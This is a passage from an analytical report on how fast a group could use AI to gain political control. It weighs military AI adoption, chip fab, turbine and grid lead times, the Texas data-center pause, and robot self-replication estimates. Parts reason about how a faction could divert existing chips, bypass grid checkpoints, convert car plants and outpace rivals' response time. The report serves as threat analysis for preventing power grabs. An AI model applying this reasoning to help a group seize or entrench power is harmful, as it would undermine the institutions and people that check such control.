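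These totals don't separate Maven's contribution from other factors. Planners could have prepared much of the first day's list beforehand, and according to Al-Monitor (2026) the Pentagon declined to comment on how the system had performed. After three weeks American forces had slowed to 300 to 500 targets a day, and the average over the 38 days was about 340. If the software could process thousands of targets a day, something else limited the pace, most likely aircraft, munitions and the supply of targets worth hitting. By July Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, had reportedly told Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the target list.

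Pentagon officials regard the campaign as a success for AI. Cooper said in March that AI let commanders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, called the result "magic on the battlefield". A speaker at a Palantir event claimed that cutting the time between detection and strike from hours to seconds makes an adversary obsolete.

Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, thinks leaders have confused speed and scale with victory. He points to the state of the war nine months after it began. The first day's strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and his son replaced him. O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that Iran was still attacking American forces in the region in November and that the Strait of Hormuz remained effectively blockaded. Trump and his vice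 president acknowledged that the war had probably contributed to their party's defeats in the midterm elections.

Feldstein is right about strategic results, at least so far. The United States had the software and the aircraft and carried out 13,000 successful strikes, but it still did not control Iran. This doesn't show that Maven failed, because the software did what its users asked of it. Air power alone has seldom forced a government to give up, so the war would have been hard to win at any speed of targeting. But Maven's defenders mostly cite counts of targets, which don't measure strategic results.

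The Iranian case is also a test, though only a partial one, of Aschenbrenner's suggestion that a small drone swarm could win a war by threatening every opposing leader with death. The Iranian state survived the killing of one leader, but Aschenbrenner's scenario involves all of them at once.

In the drone example, a faction that already had its fleet spent ten months on the product and training, and four on turning usable power into control. The ten months might shrink to one or two if the faction could put a new model into software that its crews already used every day, as Maven's users can. Iran's case suggests that four months is far too short to gain control of a hostile country, but the faction wants to hold its own capital, where it may already have police and officials on its side.

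### Does military AI escape the usual brakes?

Kapoor and Narayanan left military AI out of their argument that AI will spread slowly. Scott Sullivan, a law professor at West Point, has tried to explain why military AI should be an exception, calling it an "abnormal" technology.

He explains this partly by incentives. A hospital that adopts an unproven tool risks a lawsuit, while a military that waits risks losing to an enemy that adopted it sooner. Hegseth's strategy also penalizes hesitation by ordering a review of funding for exercises that don't make meaningful use of AI. No authority can impose such a rule on thousands of private firms.

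Militaries also shift the harm from their mistakes onto taxpayers, who pay for failed projects, and civilians, who suffer from bad targeting. Israel's AI tools raised the number of targets it identified in Gaza from 50 a year to 100 a day. Sullivan points out that the law of war weighs expected civilian deaths strike by strike, so a longer list of lawful targets permits more deaths in total without any strike breaking the rule.

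Secrecy makes errors harder to find. A judge may notice if a chatbot invents a legal precedent, but outsiders can rarely check a classified targeting system. On the first day of the Iran war, American forces apparently bombed a girls' school in Minab, and reported death tolls range from 156 to at least 175. Press reports blamed outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and too much reliance on AI. Almost nine months later, the Pentagon hadn't released the findings of its inquiry.

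Sullivan's argument explains the user numbers well. It is weaker evidence that militaries will soon fight or govern differently, because the constraints that militaries lack also provide feedback. A company finds out that its software doesn't work when customers leave. An organization with weak feedback can adopt a tool within weeks but take years to learn what it is good for. Larry Lewis, who advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told *Newsweek* that militaries that don't assess the effects of AI operations can't know whether the tools help.

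Maven's first year in Somalia fits that description. Stanley likewise said that the Pentagon is good at tactical uses but not at connecting its supply chains, back to procurement, for a war of 90 or 180 days. GAO found in April 2025 that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its plan to link the sensors and commanders of all the services, a plan that Maven is supposed to serve. Hegseth's own strategy says that an AI-first force has to reinvent its procedures as if today's AI had existed when it wrote them, and giving people accounts on GenAI.mil doesn't do that.

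### Reorganizing takes longer than installing

The Pentagon is now attempting a reorganization of that kind. On September 30, 2026, Hegseth proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, a single four-star headquarters for the military's scattered drone efforts. He put Owen West of the Defense Innovation Unit in charge of the team assigned to create it. West's team issued a schedule on November 30, which Vincent (2026) obtained for *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

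It gave the team until December 4 to send guidance to the forces and to tell the services to create careers in robotics. The team was to consult Congress about the command's powers by December 31, and the Pentagon was to send Trump its choice of commander by January 7. The command is supposed to reach initial operational capability, which is only the start of its work, by October 1, 2027, a year and a day after Hegseth's announcement.

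Congress would have to pass a law to create a new command of this kind. If it doesn't, the schedule's fallback is for Hegseth to delegate powers he already has. The result would probably be a weaker headquarters, without the authority over budgets and personnel that makes a service independent. Even on the Pentagon's optimistic timetable, creating the command takes about twice as long as GenAI.mil took to pass 1.3 million users.

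Oversight has moved even more slowly. In 2022 the Pentagon adopted a plan for responsible AI that covered areas such as testing and training. GAO reported in October 2026 that the office in charge had filled only three of its ten authorized posts by February, and that 29 of the plan's 64 efforts were still incomplete in April. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, adds that the council overseeing the work didn't meet between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials told GAO that other priorities, including guidance on generative AI, had delayed the work.

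The empty posts could also make misuse harder to notice. Seven of the responsible AI office's ten posts were empty while the number of users rose nearly nineteenfold. The office isn't there to catch a faction plotting against the government, but its staff test these systems and know which units use them and for what, so they would be among the first to see an unusual use.

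## How long do chip factories, power plants and grid connections take?

GenAI.mil could spread through the Pentagon within months because the chips behind it already existed and had electricity. Adding more chips and electricity takes years. A new factory for advanced chips takes three to five years to reach high-volume production. A buyer who orders a large gas turbine today will probably wait about five years for it, and a new American power plant typically takes more than five years to go from its first request for a grid connection to selling electricity.

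These waits limit how fast the world's total computing power can grow. They slow a group seeking political control only if it needs more computing power than it already has. Better software could get more work out of existing chips, and their owner could also divert them from other uses.

### Chip factories

The Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in April 2026 that a new factory takes two to three years to build and another one to two to reach full output, according to SemiWiki, a website that follows the chip industry. In July, Wei said the whole sequence takes five to seven years if engineers first have to develop a new manufacturing process (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026).

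Fabs also take about twice as long to build in the United States as in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much* gives estimates, in months, from Exyte, an engineering company that builds them:

| Region | Permits and design | Construction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 14–20 | 24 | 38 |
| Europe | 10–18 | 24 | 34 |
| Singapore and Malaysia | 7–15 | 16 | 23 |
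| Taiwan | 6–13 | 13 | 19 |

Each total counts only the shortest time for permits and design, so a slow permit could add six or seven months in the United States or Taiwan. Taiwanese officials approve projects faster, and building crews there work around the clock and have built so many fabs that they need less detailed blueprints. The United States has exempted some fabs from federal environmental reviews, but this doesn't change the differences in work schedules and experience.

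Skilled labor is scarce because building a fab is so intricate. A typical advanced fab takes 30 to 40 million working hours to build and holds about 2,000 machines, each with around 50 connections for things such as power, gases and water. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab in May 2020 and planned to finish it by 2024 (TIME, *Taiwanese Chipmaker Plans to Build $12 Billion Factory in Arizona*, 2020). It then couldn't find enough people who knew how to install the equipment (Fortune, 2024). Commercial production began in the fourth quarter of 2024, about four and a half years after the announcement (Focus Taiwan). The second Arizona fab, which TSMC first hoped to open in 2026, should reach volume production in the third quarter of 2027 (Observer, *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges*, 2026).

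TSMC builds much faster in Taiwan. In October 2026 Wei announced another fab in Tainan for 3-nanometer chips, which TSMC already makes in large numbers. He expects volume production in the first half of 2028, 15 to 20 months after the announcement, according to UDN's *整理包／「掌握每一個機會」產業景氣風向球 台積電法說會八大重點一次看* (2026). The actual build time may be longer, because TSMC probably starts work before it tells investors. In April Wei had described a different Tainan fab as a new addition, although it was due to open within about a year (TechSoda's *TSMC Q1 Earnings* (2026)).

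TSMC is also converting machines in Taiwan from its older 5-nanometer process to 3-nanometer production, and Wei expects capacity for its newest 2-nanometer chips to more than double in 2027. If a government froze all new fab projects today, chip output would therefore still rise for several years as factories already under construction opened.

A newcomer has no such pipeline. Elon Musk wants Terafab, a chip project of his companies Tesla and SpaceX, to produce a test chip in May or June 2027 and reach volume production in the second half of 2028. He says the schedule is very uncertain. Meeting it would contradict much of what Wei has told investors about shortcuts.

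### Lithography machines and memory

Chip factories depend on a few specialist suppliers. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on silicon, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet type that the most advanced chips require. Industry estimates of the wait for one have usually been 12 to 18 months. ASML and the American toolmaker Applied Materials have order backlogs worth billions of dollars and would have to expand their own factories to deliver faster, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC to reportedly speed up fab building in the US*. TSMC said in July that it foresaw no bottleneck because it plans its orders with toolmakers well in advance, but a new chipmaker would have to wait behind TSMC.

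AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor and feed it data quickly. SK hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all of it. In April 2024, SK hynix decided to turn its M15X site in South Korea into a plant for this memory. It opened the clean room a year and a half later, in October 2025, with most of the equipment still to install. Testing can add more time. Samsung spent over a year trying to get Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, to approve one generation of its memory.

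### Turbines, transformers, grid connections and reactors

The largest AI data centers use as much electricity as a city, and developers in the United States mostly want to power them with natural gas. Javier Cavada of Mitsubishi Power told S&P Global that delivery times for large gas turbines have risen from two years just after the pandemic to five or more (*Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand*, 2026). Annual demand has passed 100 gigawatts, more than three times the average before the pandemic. Cavada attributed the delays to limited supply chain capacity rather than a lack of money or demand.

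The order book of GE Vernova, the main American manufacturer, supports him. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that the company had 116 gigawatts of turbines on order or reserved in July 2026. It planned to build 20 gigawatts a year from that autumn, 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030 (Turbomachinery International, 2026). Even if output rises on schedule, clearing that backlog will take until about the start of 2031. New factory machines take 6 to 12 months to reach their planned output, according to MarketBeat's *GE Vernova Raises Gas Contract Outlook, Sees $250 Billion Backlog by 2027* (2026). The Japanese investor SoftBank has a contract for nearly 8 gigawatts at a single site in Ohio and has paid more than half the price, but large shipments won't begin until 2028 or 2029.

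Buyers can still pay to move ahead of others. Siemens Energy, which is booked out until its 2028 fiscal year, says that customers will pay extra for faster delivery (S&P Global). A government could also take over another buyer's place in the queue. The five-year wait is therefore a good guide to how quickly a whole country can add gas power, but its ruler might get a few turbines sooner.

Large transformers, which raise and lower the voltage of electricity as it travels, arrive sooner. Clean Power Press (2026), an unsigned industry site, estimates the wait at 24 to 36 months, which is only a rough guide. Manufacturers build the biggest units to order, with a lot of handwork, and test each one before shipping.

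A power plant also has to connect to the grid. The grid operator first studies whether existing lines can carry the plant's output and which upgrades the developer must pay for. In 2025, the median project took well over three years to go from its connection request to a signed agreement, and more than five to reach commercial operation, according to July 2026 findings from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported by the American Public Power Association. In 2005, the median time in the queue was 20 months, according to Advanced Energy United (2026), a business association.

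Many grid connection requests slow the queue without producing any power. Of the capacity that developers proposed between 2000 and 2020, only 13% was running by the end of 2025, and 75% had been withdrawn. The backlog peaked at nearly 2,600 gigawatts at the end of 2023. It had fallen to 1,919 gigawatts by the end of June 2026, according to Interconnection.fyi's *Queues Are Healing* (2026), which also found that projects were moving faster.

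Nuclear plants take the longest. Georgia Power and its partners applied in 2008 for a license to build two reactors at the Vogtle plant, received it in 2012 and opened the reactors in 2023 and 2024, about seven years behind schedule. Regulators had to approve a new design, the builders had little recent experience building reactors, and the company that designed them went bankrupt partway through. China builds reactors much faster, but even there construction alone usually takes five years or more.

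### Colossus in 122 days

In 2024 xAI, Musk's AI company, turned an empty appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee, into a data center for its Colossus supercomputer without waiting for any of this. xAI says it installed the first 100,000 Nvidia chips in 122 days and doubled the number in another 92.

The local grid could at first supply only a small part of the electricity xAI needed for Colossus, and the regional power authority didn't approve a 150-megawatt supply until November 2024. xAI brought in gas turbines on trailers to generate its own power. Environmental groups and nearby residents objected to the pollution and argued that xAI needed an air permit before running the turbines. The county issued a permit for 15 of them in July 2025, about a year after the first ones had started. For Colossus 2, a larger successor, xAI again used an existing warehouse and put turbines across the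 state line in Mississippi.

Colossus is strong evidence that a determined developer can get around the grid queue. Permits did little to delay xAI, which ran turbines before it obtained the permit. But Colossus is weak evidence that developers can avoid the long lead times for chips. Nvidia's suppliers made the 100,000 chips in fabs that had taken years to build, and other customers would have bought them if xAI hadn't. The trailer turbines also already existed, and there would not be enough of them if every developer wanted them at once. In the second quarter of 2026, GE Vernova signed contracts for 61 turbines of a smaller type based on aircraft engines, which suit this kind of site.

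For political control, one exceptional site may matter more than the national average. A group that can get chips can apparently have them running within months, and would have to wait years only if it needed chips nobody had made yet.

### Three feedback loops

AI might also speed up its own supply of computing power. Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill describe how in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), a paper from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. In each of their three feedback loops, better AI does work that leads to still better AI, and each loop has a built-in delay.

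| Loop | What AI would do | Delay in each round | Chance that the loop speeds up by itself | Who would gain power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Improve training methods, data and the way models use computing power | About three months to train a leading model; less for later adjustments | 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best algorithms, mostly in the United States |
| Chip technology | Design better chips and better machines for making them | Many months to bring the technology into fabs and produce the chips | 65% | Also the chip industries of countries such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
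| Chip production | Use robots to mine materials and to build and run fabs | Years to build a new fab | 80% | Also countries that can expand industry quickly, such as China and the Gulf states |

The percentages are the researchers' rough estimates and leave out human obstacles such as regulation and war. A loop speeds up if doubling the effort more than doubles the output, because the next round then has more than twice as much to work with. For software, Davidson and a colleague estimated that each doubling of research effort produces 1.2 doublings of output, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. The loop would soon slow down at 0.4 and accelerate sharply at 3.6. Whether the argument from delay is right depends heavily on where the true value lies in that range.

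The order of the delays weakens the argument that they would limit political control. The software loop would probably start first, because the work is entirely virtual and AI companies already own all the data and tools. It could complete about twelve three-month rounds in the 38 months that Exyte allows for building one American fab. It would also concentrate power the most, perhaps in a single company. The slower loops need factories, mines and power plants in many countries, which would give many governments and companies a say in them.

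Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also think the delays may shrink. In their fastest scenario, AI improves enough through software alone to find quicker ways of making chips, so the slower loops start with much shorter delays. A better chip design can sometimes go straight into an existing fab. But design work alone seems unlikely to remove the 30 to 40 million hours of labor needed to build a new fab, and whether machines could supply that labor depends on how quickly the number of robots can grow. Factory construction should therefore stay slow for some time after software has sped up.

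### Three years without new chips

How much would a freeze on new chips hold back a group that already has some? The amount of AI work it can do at once is roughly

N = C / r

where N is the number of copies of a model it can run, C is its total computing power and r is the computing power each copy needs. Better software lowers r.

Suppose a company can run one million copies of an AI worker and would normally double its computing power every year. After three years it could run eight million. If it gets no new chips for those three years, C stays the same, but it can still reach eight million copies if r, the computing power each copy needs, halves every year, a total cut of 87.5%. If its computing power would otherwise have quadrupled every year, r would have to fall 64-fold, or by about 98.4%.

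The Forethought researchers cite an estimate that effective computing power has grown about tenfold a year. Effective computing power is the raw power of the chips multiplied by the gains in software efficiency. If hardware and software contributed equally, each multiplied it by about 3.2 a year, and three years of software gains would multiply it by about 32. That is four times what the company needs to offset yearly doubling over the same period, and half of what it needs to offset yearly quadrupling.

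The equal split is an assumption, and there are reasons to expect smaller gains. The estimate mainly concerns the cost of training models, which may fall at a different rate from the cost of running them. Researchers also test new software on chips, so a freeze would slow the research itself, and some chips would fail and not be replaced. But the researchers think software efficiency might still improve by a factor of about a trillion, a very uncertain figure, before it reaches physical limits, so the gains needn't run out within three years.

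The company can move even faster by reassigning chips it already has. If it uses 10% of them for its priority project and 90% for customers, raising the project's share to 80% immediately gives the project eight times the computing power. That equals three years of yearly doubling and requires no new permit, turbine or fab. If the computing power needed per task also falls to one eighth over the next three years, the project can do 64 times as much AI work as it did at the start, on the same chips.

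If a company diverted most of a data center's chips from serving customers, the customers would notice and the company would lose most of its revenue. A government that owned the data center, or could requisition it, would not face the loss of revenue. The lead times for fabs and power plants therefore offer little protection against a group that already holds many chips and is willing to give up other uses of them, but much more against a group that starts with few. A freeze on new chips would also help preserve whatever advantage the largest owners had when it began.

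### The Texas pause

Governments can also lengthen these waits deliberately. On August 3, 2026, Governor Greg Abbott ordered Texas regulators and the state's grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center that wanted a grid connection before any more could go ahead (Cobler 2026, *Texas data center projects must stop until state audits them*). ERCOT was then considering requests for more than 474 gigawatts, about 90% of it for data centers, while the state's highest recorded demand was 91 gigawatts (Casper 2026, *Texas Governor Halts Data Center Grid Connections Pending Audit*).

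ERCOT responded the same day by halting Batch Zero, its first joint study of large electricity users. It also stopped giving data centers and cryptocurrency mines of 75 megawatts or more approval to switch on. On September 21 Abbott also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers. The agency resumed issuing them in mid-November, but as of November 28 no public record showed that the pause on grid connections had ended, according to The National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. ERCOT had until December 10 to report its findings.

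The pause delayed less than the full 474 gigawatts. In September, ERCOT placed 204 projects totaling 66.4 gigawatts in its top category and excluded 373 projects totaling 302.2 gigawatts from the study. The head of the state utility commission had said in June that much of the proposed demand would never arrive. The audit covered up to 300 projects, and ERCOT had planned some of it before Abbott's order (Cobler (2026), in *Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals*).

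Abbott's order was meant to protect the grid, water supplies and local communities, and had little to do with what AI systems can do. Sites that generate all their own power, and sites in the roughly 50 counties outside ERCOT's region, may be exempt, according to The National Law Review's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). Lawyers quickly suggested that developers in a hurry consider options outside the ERCOT process, according to Mondaq's *Recent Developments In Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026). xAI's method in Memphis is one such option.

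The pause shows how short the response time, Tr, can be. ERCOT acted within a day because every project that wanted grid power already needed its approval. A legislature without such a checkpoint could have taken years to create one. But the order applied only to data centers waiting for a connection. Data centers already running kept their power, and a group planning to act quickly would have its chips in one of those.

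## How fast could robots and automated factories multiply?

Much of the time it takes to build chip factories and power plants comes from human work. If machines could do that work and also build more machines, each round of construction could supply the labor for a larger one. Some researchers expect this to cause an industrial explosion, in which robots that build robots and factories make physical output grow far faster than ever before. They measure its speed by the doubling time, which is how long a growing quantity takes to double.

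### Robots at work today

Factories worldwide had 5 million industrial robots in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed just over 600,000 that year, and the federation expects 655,000 installations in 2026 and 806,000 in 2029. At 9% growth a year, the number of robots would double in about eight years. Most of these machines repeat motions that an engineer programmed in advance, so moving one to a new job is expensive.

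Humanoid robots, which can in principle work wherever people do, are much rarer. The federation counted about 7,000 sold in 2025 for industrial and professional use, according to The Business Times' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026). Sales have since jumped, but estimates differ. For the first half of 2026, ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists one worldwide count of 19,100 and another, from Counterpoint Research, of over 22,000, while a Chinese industry alliance claims that Chinese makers alone shipped over 30,000. Counterpoint puts the first nine months at over 38,000, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026). To reach Bank of America's forecast of 90,000 for the whole year, makers would have to ship more in the last three months than in the previous nine.

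Few of these robots do industrial work. Over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of the year went to entertainment, research, education and data collection, and 19% to guiding visitors and shoppers, according to Counterpoint figures reported by UDN. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Counterpoint still describes factory and warehouse use as proof of concept. Carmakers, among the most eager early users, are testing humanoids in their plants in single- or double-digit numbers.

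Robots with modern AI can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. In China, Agibot's robots load machines and do some assembly, and Galbot's have gone from trials to daily work in pharmacies. But doing a task all day is much harder than doing it once on video. If a job has 20 steps and the robot gets each one right 99% of the time, it will fail the job nearly one time in five. At 99.9% per step, it will fail about one time in 50, which may still be too often on a production line that makes thousands of items a day.

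### Three stages of an industrial explosion

In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, who worked on the three feedback loops in AI research and chips, describe how physical production might speed up. They call the piece a rough research note and divide the speedup into AI-directed human labor, fully autonomous robot factories, and nanotechnology.

In the first stage, AI directs human workers, so no new robots are needed. Workers wear cameras and microphones, and an AI system watches them, advises each one and coordinates whole sites. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that this could make individual workers about twice as productive, because the best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times the average. Better-run organizations could triple output again, which is roughly the gap between top firms and the average. Office workers who lose their jobs to AI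 could then double the manual workforce. Together these gains multiply to 12, which they round to about ten. But the gains overlap, since top firms do well partly because they hire better workers, so the true figure is probably lower.

In the second stage, robots replace manual workers and can build more robots without human help. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways. The first starts from American manufacturing in 2022, when each dollar of factories and machines produced about 48 cents of value. If all of that value consisted of new factories and machines, the stock would double in about two years. They think superhuman management could cut this to a year or less.

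The other estimate starts from wages. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night at twice the average pace would do the work of six people, worth $240,000 a year, so a $100,000 robot would pay for itself in five months. But the price of a robot today covers only the use of an existing factory, and robots that multiplied this fast would need new ones. Building those factories raises the doubling time from five months to between one and two years. Replacing paid engineers with cheap AI would lower it to about one year.

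Davidson and Hadshar put less weight on the wage estimate and end their appendix with a more cautious figure for the real world, "on the order of a few years". By their count, the world's robot stock most recently took six years to double. They expect growth to accelerate as makers gain experience, with the growth rate doubling after every one to five doublings of the stock.

The case for the third stage, nanotechnology, is an analogy with small animals. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so very small machines might multiply as quickly. No existing machine can copy itself nearly that fast.

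### How fast can an economy copy itself?

The most detailed estimate is in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, who has a doctorate in physics and works at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving. He assumes that AI can do all the mental work people do and that no other technology improves. He argues that such AI could also operate robots. People have used remote-controlled manipulators to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s, which shows that a machine under competent control can do skilled work.

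His method begins with input-output tables, which the economist Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. To build the tables, the US government asks businesses what they buy and from which industries, and adds up the answers. The entry for aluminum smelting records the electricity and ore that smelters need, and the entry for aircraft manufacturing records the aluminum. In 1945 Leontief used such tables to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed American tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

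An economy that consumes nothing can put everything it makes into three uses:

x = Ax + Dx + gBx

In the equation x = Ax + Dx + gBx, x is the output of every industry, Ax is the materials and services used up in producing it, Dx replaces worn-out equipment, and gBx is the new equipment the economy needs to grow at rate g. Suppose an economy makes only one product, a machine that can build copies of itself. Machines worth $100 produce $90 of new machines in a year, of which $20 are used up in production and $10 replace worn-out ones. That leaves $60 to add to the stock, so g is 0.6 a year and the economy doubles in about 14 months.

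How fast an economy with hundreds of industries can grow depends on their mix, because an economy with plenty of steel but few machine tools can't use all its steel. The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which all the industries can grow together. In this calculation, robots and computers count as more equipment that the economy has to build.

*The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026), Binder's longer technical series, adds the costs one at a time. The table gives the resulting doubling times in years, and each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

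| Costs included | Factories keep today's hours | Factories run day and night, with normal downtime | Factories never stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None; labor is free | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers to replace workers | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Construction delays | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Some output goes to consumers | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder thinks an automated economy would fall between the last two columns. In the August essay, he estimates that it would double roughly every year, or in "well under two years" with construction delays. Even if robots and computing both cost ten times as much as he assumes, the doubling time with day-and-night work rises only from about 0.9 years to 1.5.

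Construction delays also matter less than the waits for fabs described earlier might suggest. The table assumes that capital in buildings sits idle for six months on average, which corresponds to about a year of construction because builders spend the money gradually. Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days. If every building in the economy took four years, the doubling time would still be about 17 months, without accounting for consumption and more expensive mining.

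Binder leaves queues out of these delays. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, he explains that multi-year backlogs for turbines and transformers reflect the length of the queue, not the time it takes to build each unit. Leaving queues out makes sense for an economy that has already expanded its turbine factories, but a group that wants a turbine today still has to join the queue.

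The third part also drops the assumption that robots would use today's production methods, and estimates doubling times of four to eight months. Modern factories use a lot of machinery to save on wages, which would make little sense if labor were nearly free. A 1947 steel mill needed many more workers but less equipment for each ton of steel, so it could pay for itself sooner. Binder expects much smaller gains from better management than Davidson and Hadshar do. He finds that a factory at the 90th percentile produces roughly 50% more than an average one from the same inputs, and he assumes AI could close only about a third of the gap between good and bad factories.

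### The first few years are slower

These doubling times are for an economy that has already reorganized around growth. Machinery makes up 1.1% of American output today but would make up 17.1% in Binder's fastest-growing economy. Construction would rise from 4.7% to 19.5%. Binder therefore modeled the transition separately, using a simpler version of the 2017 tables with 71 sectors.

In that model, total output takes several years to double. Electricity generation takes about four years to double and another two to double again, because the industry is already large and needs a lot of equipment to expand. Robot production grows much faster, from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years. Investors would bid against each other for machine tools and construction workers, so the prices of physical goods would rise at first, and factories might even hire more people.

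How fast robots and automated factories multiply depends on how much consumption people are willing to give up in the meantime. Binder's model includes this tradeoff between consumption now and growth later. A government that cut living standards to free up steel and machinery could expand production faster than one that had to win the next election.

### From 20,000 robots to a million

Suppose a country has 20,000 robots that can do any physical job. That is about as many as all the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, though those can do far less. If their number doubles every year, the country has 160,000 after three years and 640,000 after five. It reaches a million after about 5.6 years, because growing 50-fold takes 5.64 doublings. At any other constant rate, reaching a million takes 5.64 times the doubling time.

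| Doubling time | Years from 20,000 to a million |
|---|---|
| 6 years, the most recent doubling of all robots | 34 |
| 2.2 years, Binder's estimate with consumption | 12 |
| 1.2 years, with construction delays only | 6.8 |
| 1 year | 5.6 |
| 6 months, the middle of his range for better methods | 2.8 |

The calculation assumes that everything the robots depend on, from gearboxes to electricity, grows at the same pace. It also assumes that the robots multiply only through their own work, but a government could start with factories that already exist.

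### Converting car plants

A humanoid robot is made of much the same things as a car (metal, motors, batteries, electronics and sensors), and Binder thinks mass production could bring its price down to tens of thousands of dollars. The world's carmakers build roughly 90 million vehicles a year. If the plants that make 1% of them switched to robots and built one robot in place of each car, they would produce 900,000 robots a year. If conversion took a year, the country in the example would have its million robots after about two years instead of 5.6, and if it took 18 months, after about two and a half.

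Davidson and Hadshar also expect existing factories to switch to making robots, but they give no historical example. The best one is American industry in the Second World War. Car companies stopped making civilian cars in February 1942 and turned to tanks, engines, guns and aircraft. American factories built about 19,000 military aircraft in 1941, 48,000 in 1942 and 86,000 in 1943. In 1944 output rose by only about 12%, to 96,000. Conversion therefore brings a large jump in production, but further growth depends on building new capacity.

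The quickest results came from companies that already had a working design and a contract. Chrysler finished its first tank in April 1941, about eight months after agreeing to build tanks in a new plant near Detroit. Ford had more trouble with the B-24 bomber. It broke ground on its Willow Run factory in spring 1941, completed its first bomber there about a year and a half later, and reached its goal of one an hour only in 1944. The B-24 had first flown in 1939, so none of that time went into inventing the aircraft.

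Robots should suit car plants better than bombers did, since robots are smaller than cars and share many parts with them. In other respects, the wartime precedent is less encouraging. The United States had been rearming since 1940, so much of the 1942 surge came from plants and orders that predated Pearl Harbor. The government was the main customer, could forbid the sale of new cars, and could draw on millions of unemployed people. Mass production also doesn't fix a weapon that isn't ready, as the B-29's engine trouble showed. A car plant that switched to humanoids today would produce large numbers of machines that can't yet do most factory work.

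If good enough robots existed, converting car plants to build them would remove most of the time rivals have to respond. In the drone faction example, rivals needed 30 months to notice and respond. Reaching a million robots by doubling every year would take 68 months, leaving rivals 38 months to spare. Converting car plants, which takes 18 months, would cut the total to about 30 months and eliminate that margin. But closing car plants is hard to hide, so rivals might notice much sooner.

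### Objections to rapid growth

Some tasks may resist automation, but Binder argues that people freed from other tasks could do them. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow 20-fold before it ran out of workers, and by then AI might have learned the rest. The argument is weaker if the remaining tasks require rare skills rather than ones most people can learn. For example, a shortage of people who could install the machines in a chip factory delayed TSMC in Arizona, even though the United States had plenty of workers.

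Machine tools are a more immediate problem. Binder accepts that they would be scarce at first, which is partly why his transition takes years. *Toward deep automation*, an essay on manufacturing, attributes the difficulty to designing specialized production machines and making their parts. AI could do much of the design, and computer-controlled tools and 3D printers could make single parts with little labor. But somebody has to build those tools too, and the fastest-growing economy in Binder's model needs machinery to make up about 16 times its present share of output.

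A reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* objected that advanced chips could be the bottleneck, because chipmaking is very complex and has long lead times. Binder answered that chips are only a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, so the economy could make up for delays by expanding chipmaking more. He added that he hadn't examined chips in detail, and that his data might not show a bottleneck within a larger sector. The reader still doubted that even a huge increase in spending could expand chipmaking fast enough. That doubt seems justified for the first few doublings, since extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines come from a single company. Robots that could run on older chips would largely avoid the problem.

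Regulation can slow construction, and Binder assumes in his faster estimates that AI removes all regulatory delay. He argues that a ban would not last, because the work would move to a neighboring state or a rival country, and whoever allowed robots would soon be much richer. This is a good reason to expect an industrial explosion somewhere. But the option to relocate helps a particular faction much less, since it can't easily move abroad and still take over its own country.

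Unreliable robots have spoiled ambitious plans before. In the 1980s General Motors built a "factory of the future" in Saginaw, Michigan, that was supposed to run without people. La Nación's *La fábrica del futuro* recounts that the robots couldn't tell car models apart or fit a bumper, costs rose far above budget, and GM eventually closed the plant. Binder would say that those robots could neither see nor think, and that AI now supplies both abilities. He may prove right, but his calculation assumes robots that already work, so it can't show this. A note on the Effective Altruism Forum introducing Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, similarly argues that his analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is.

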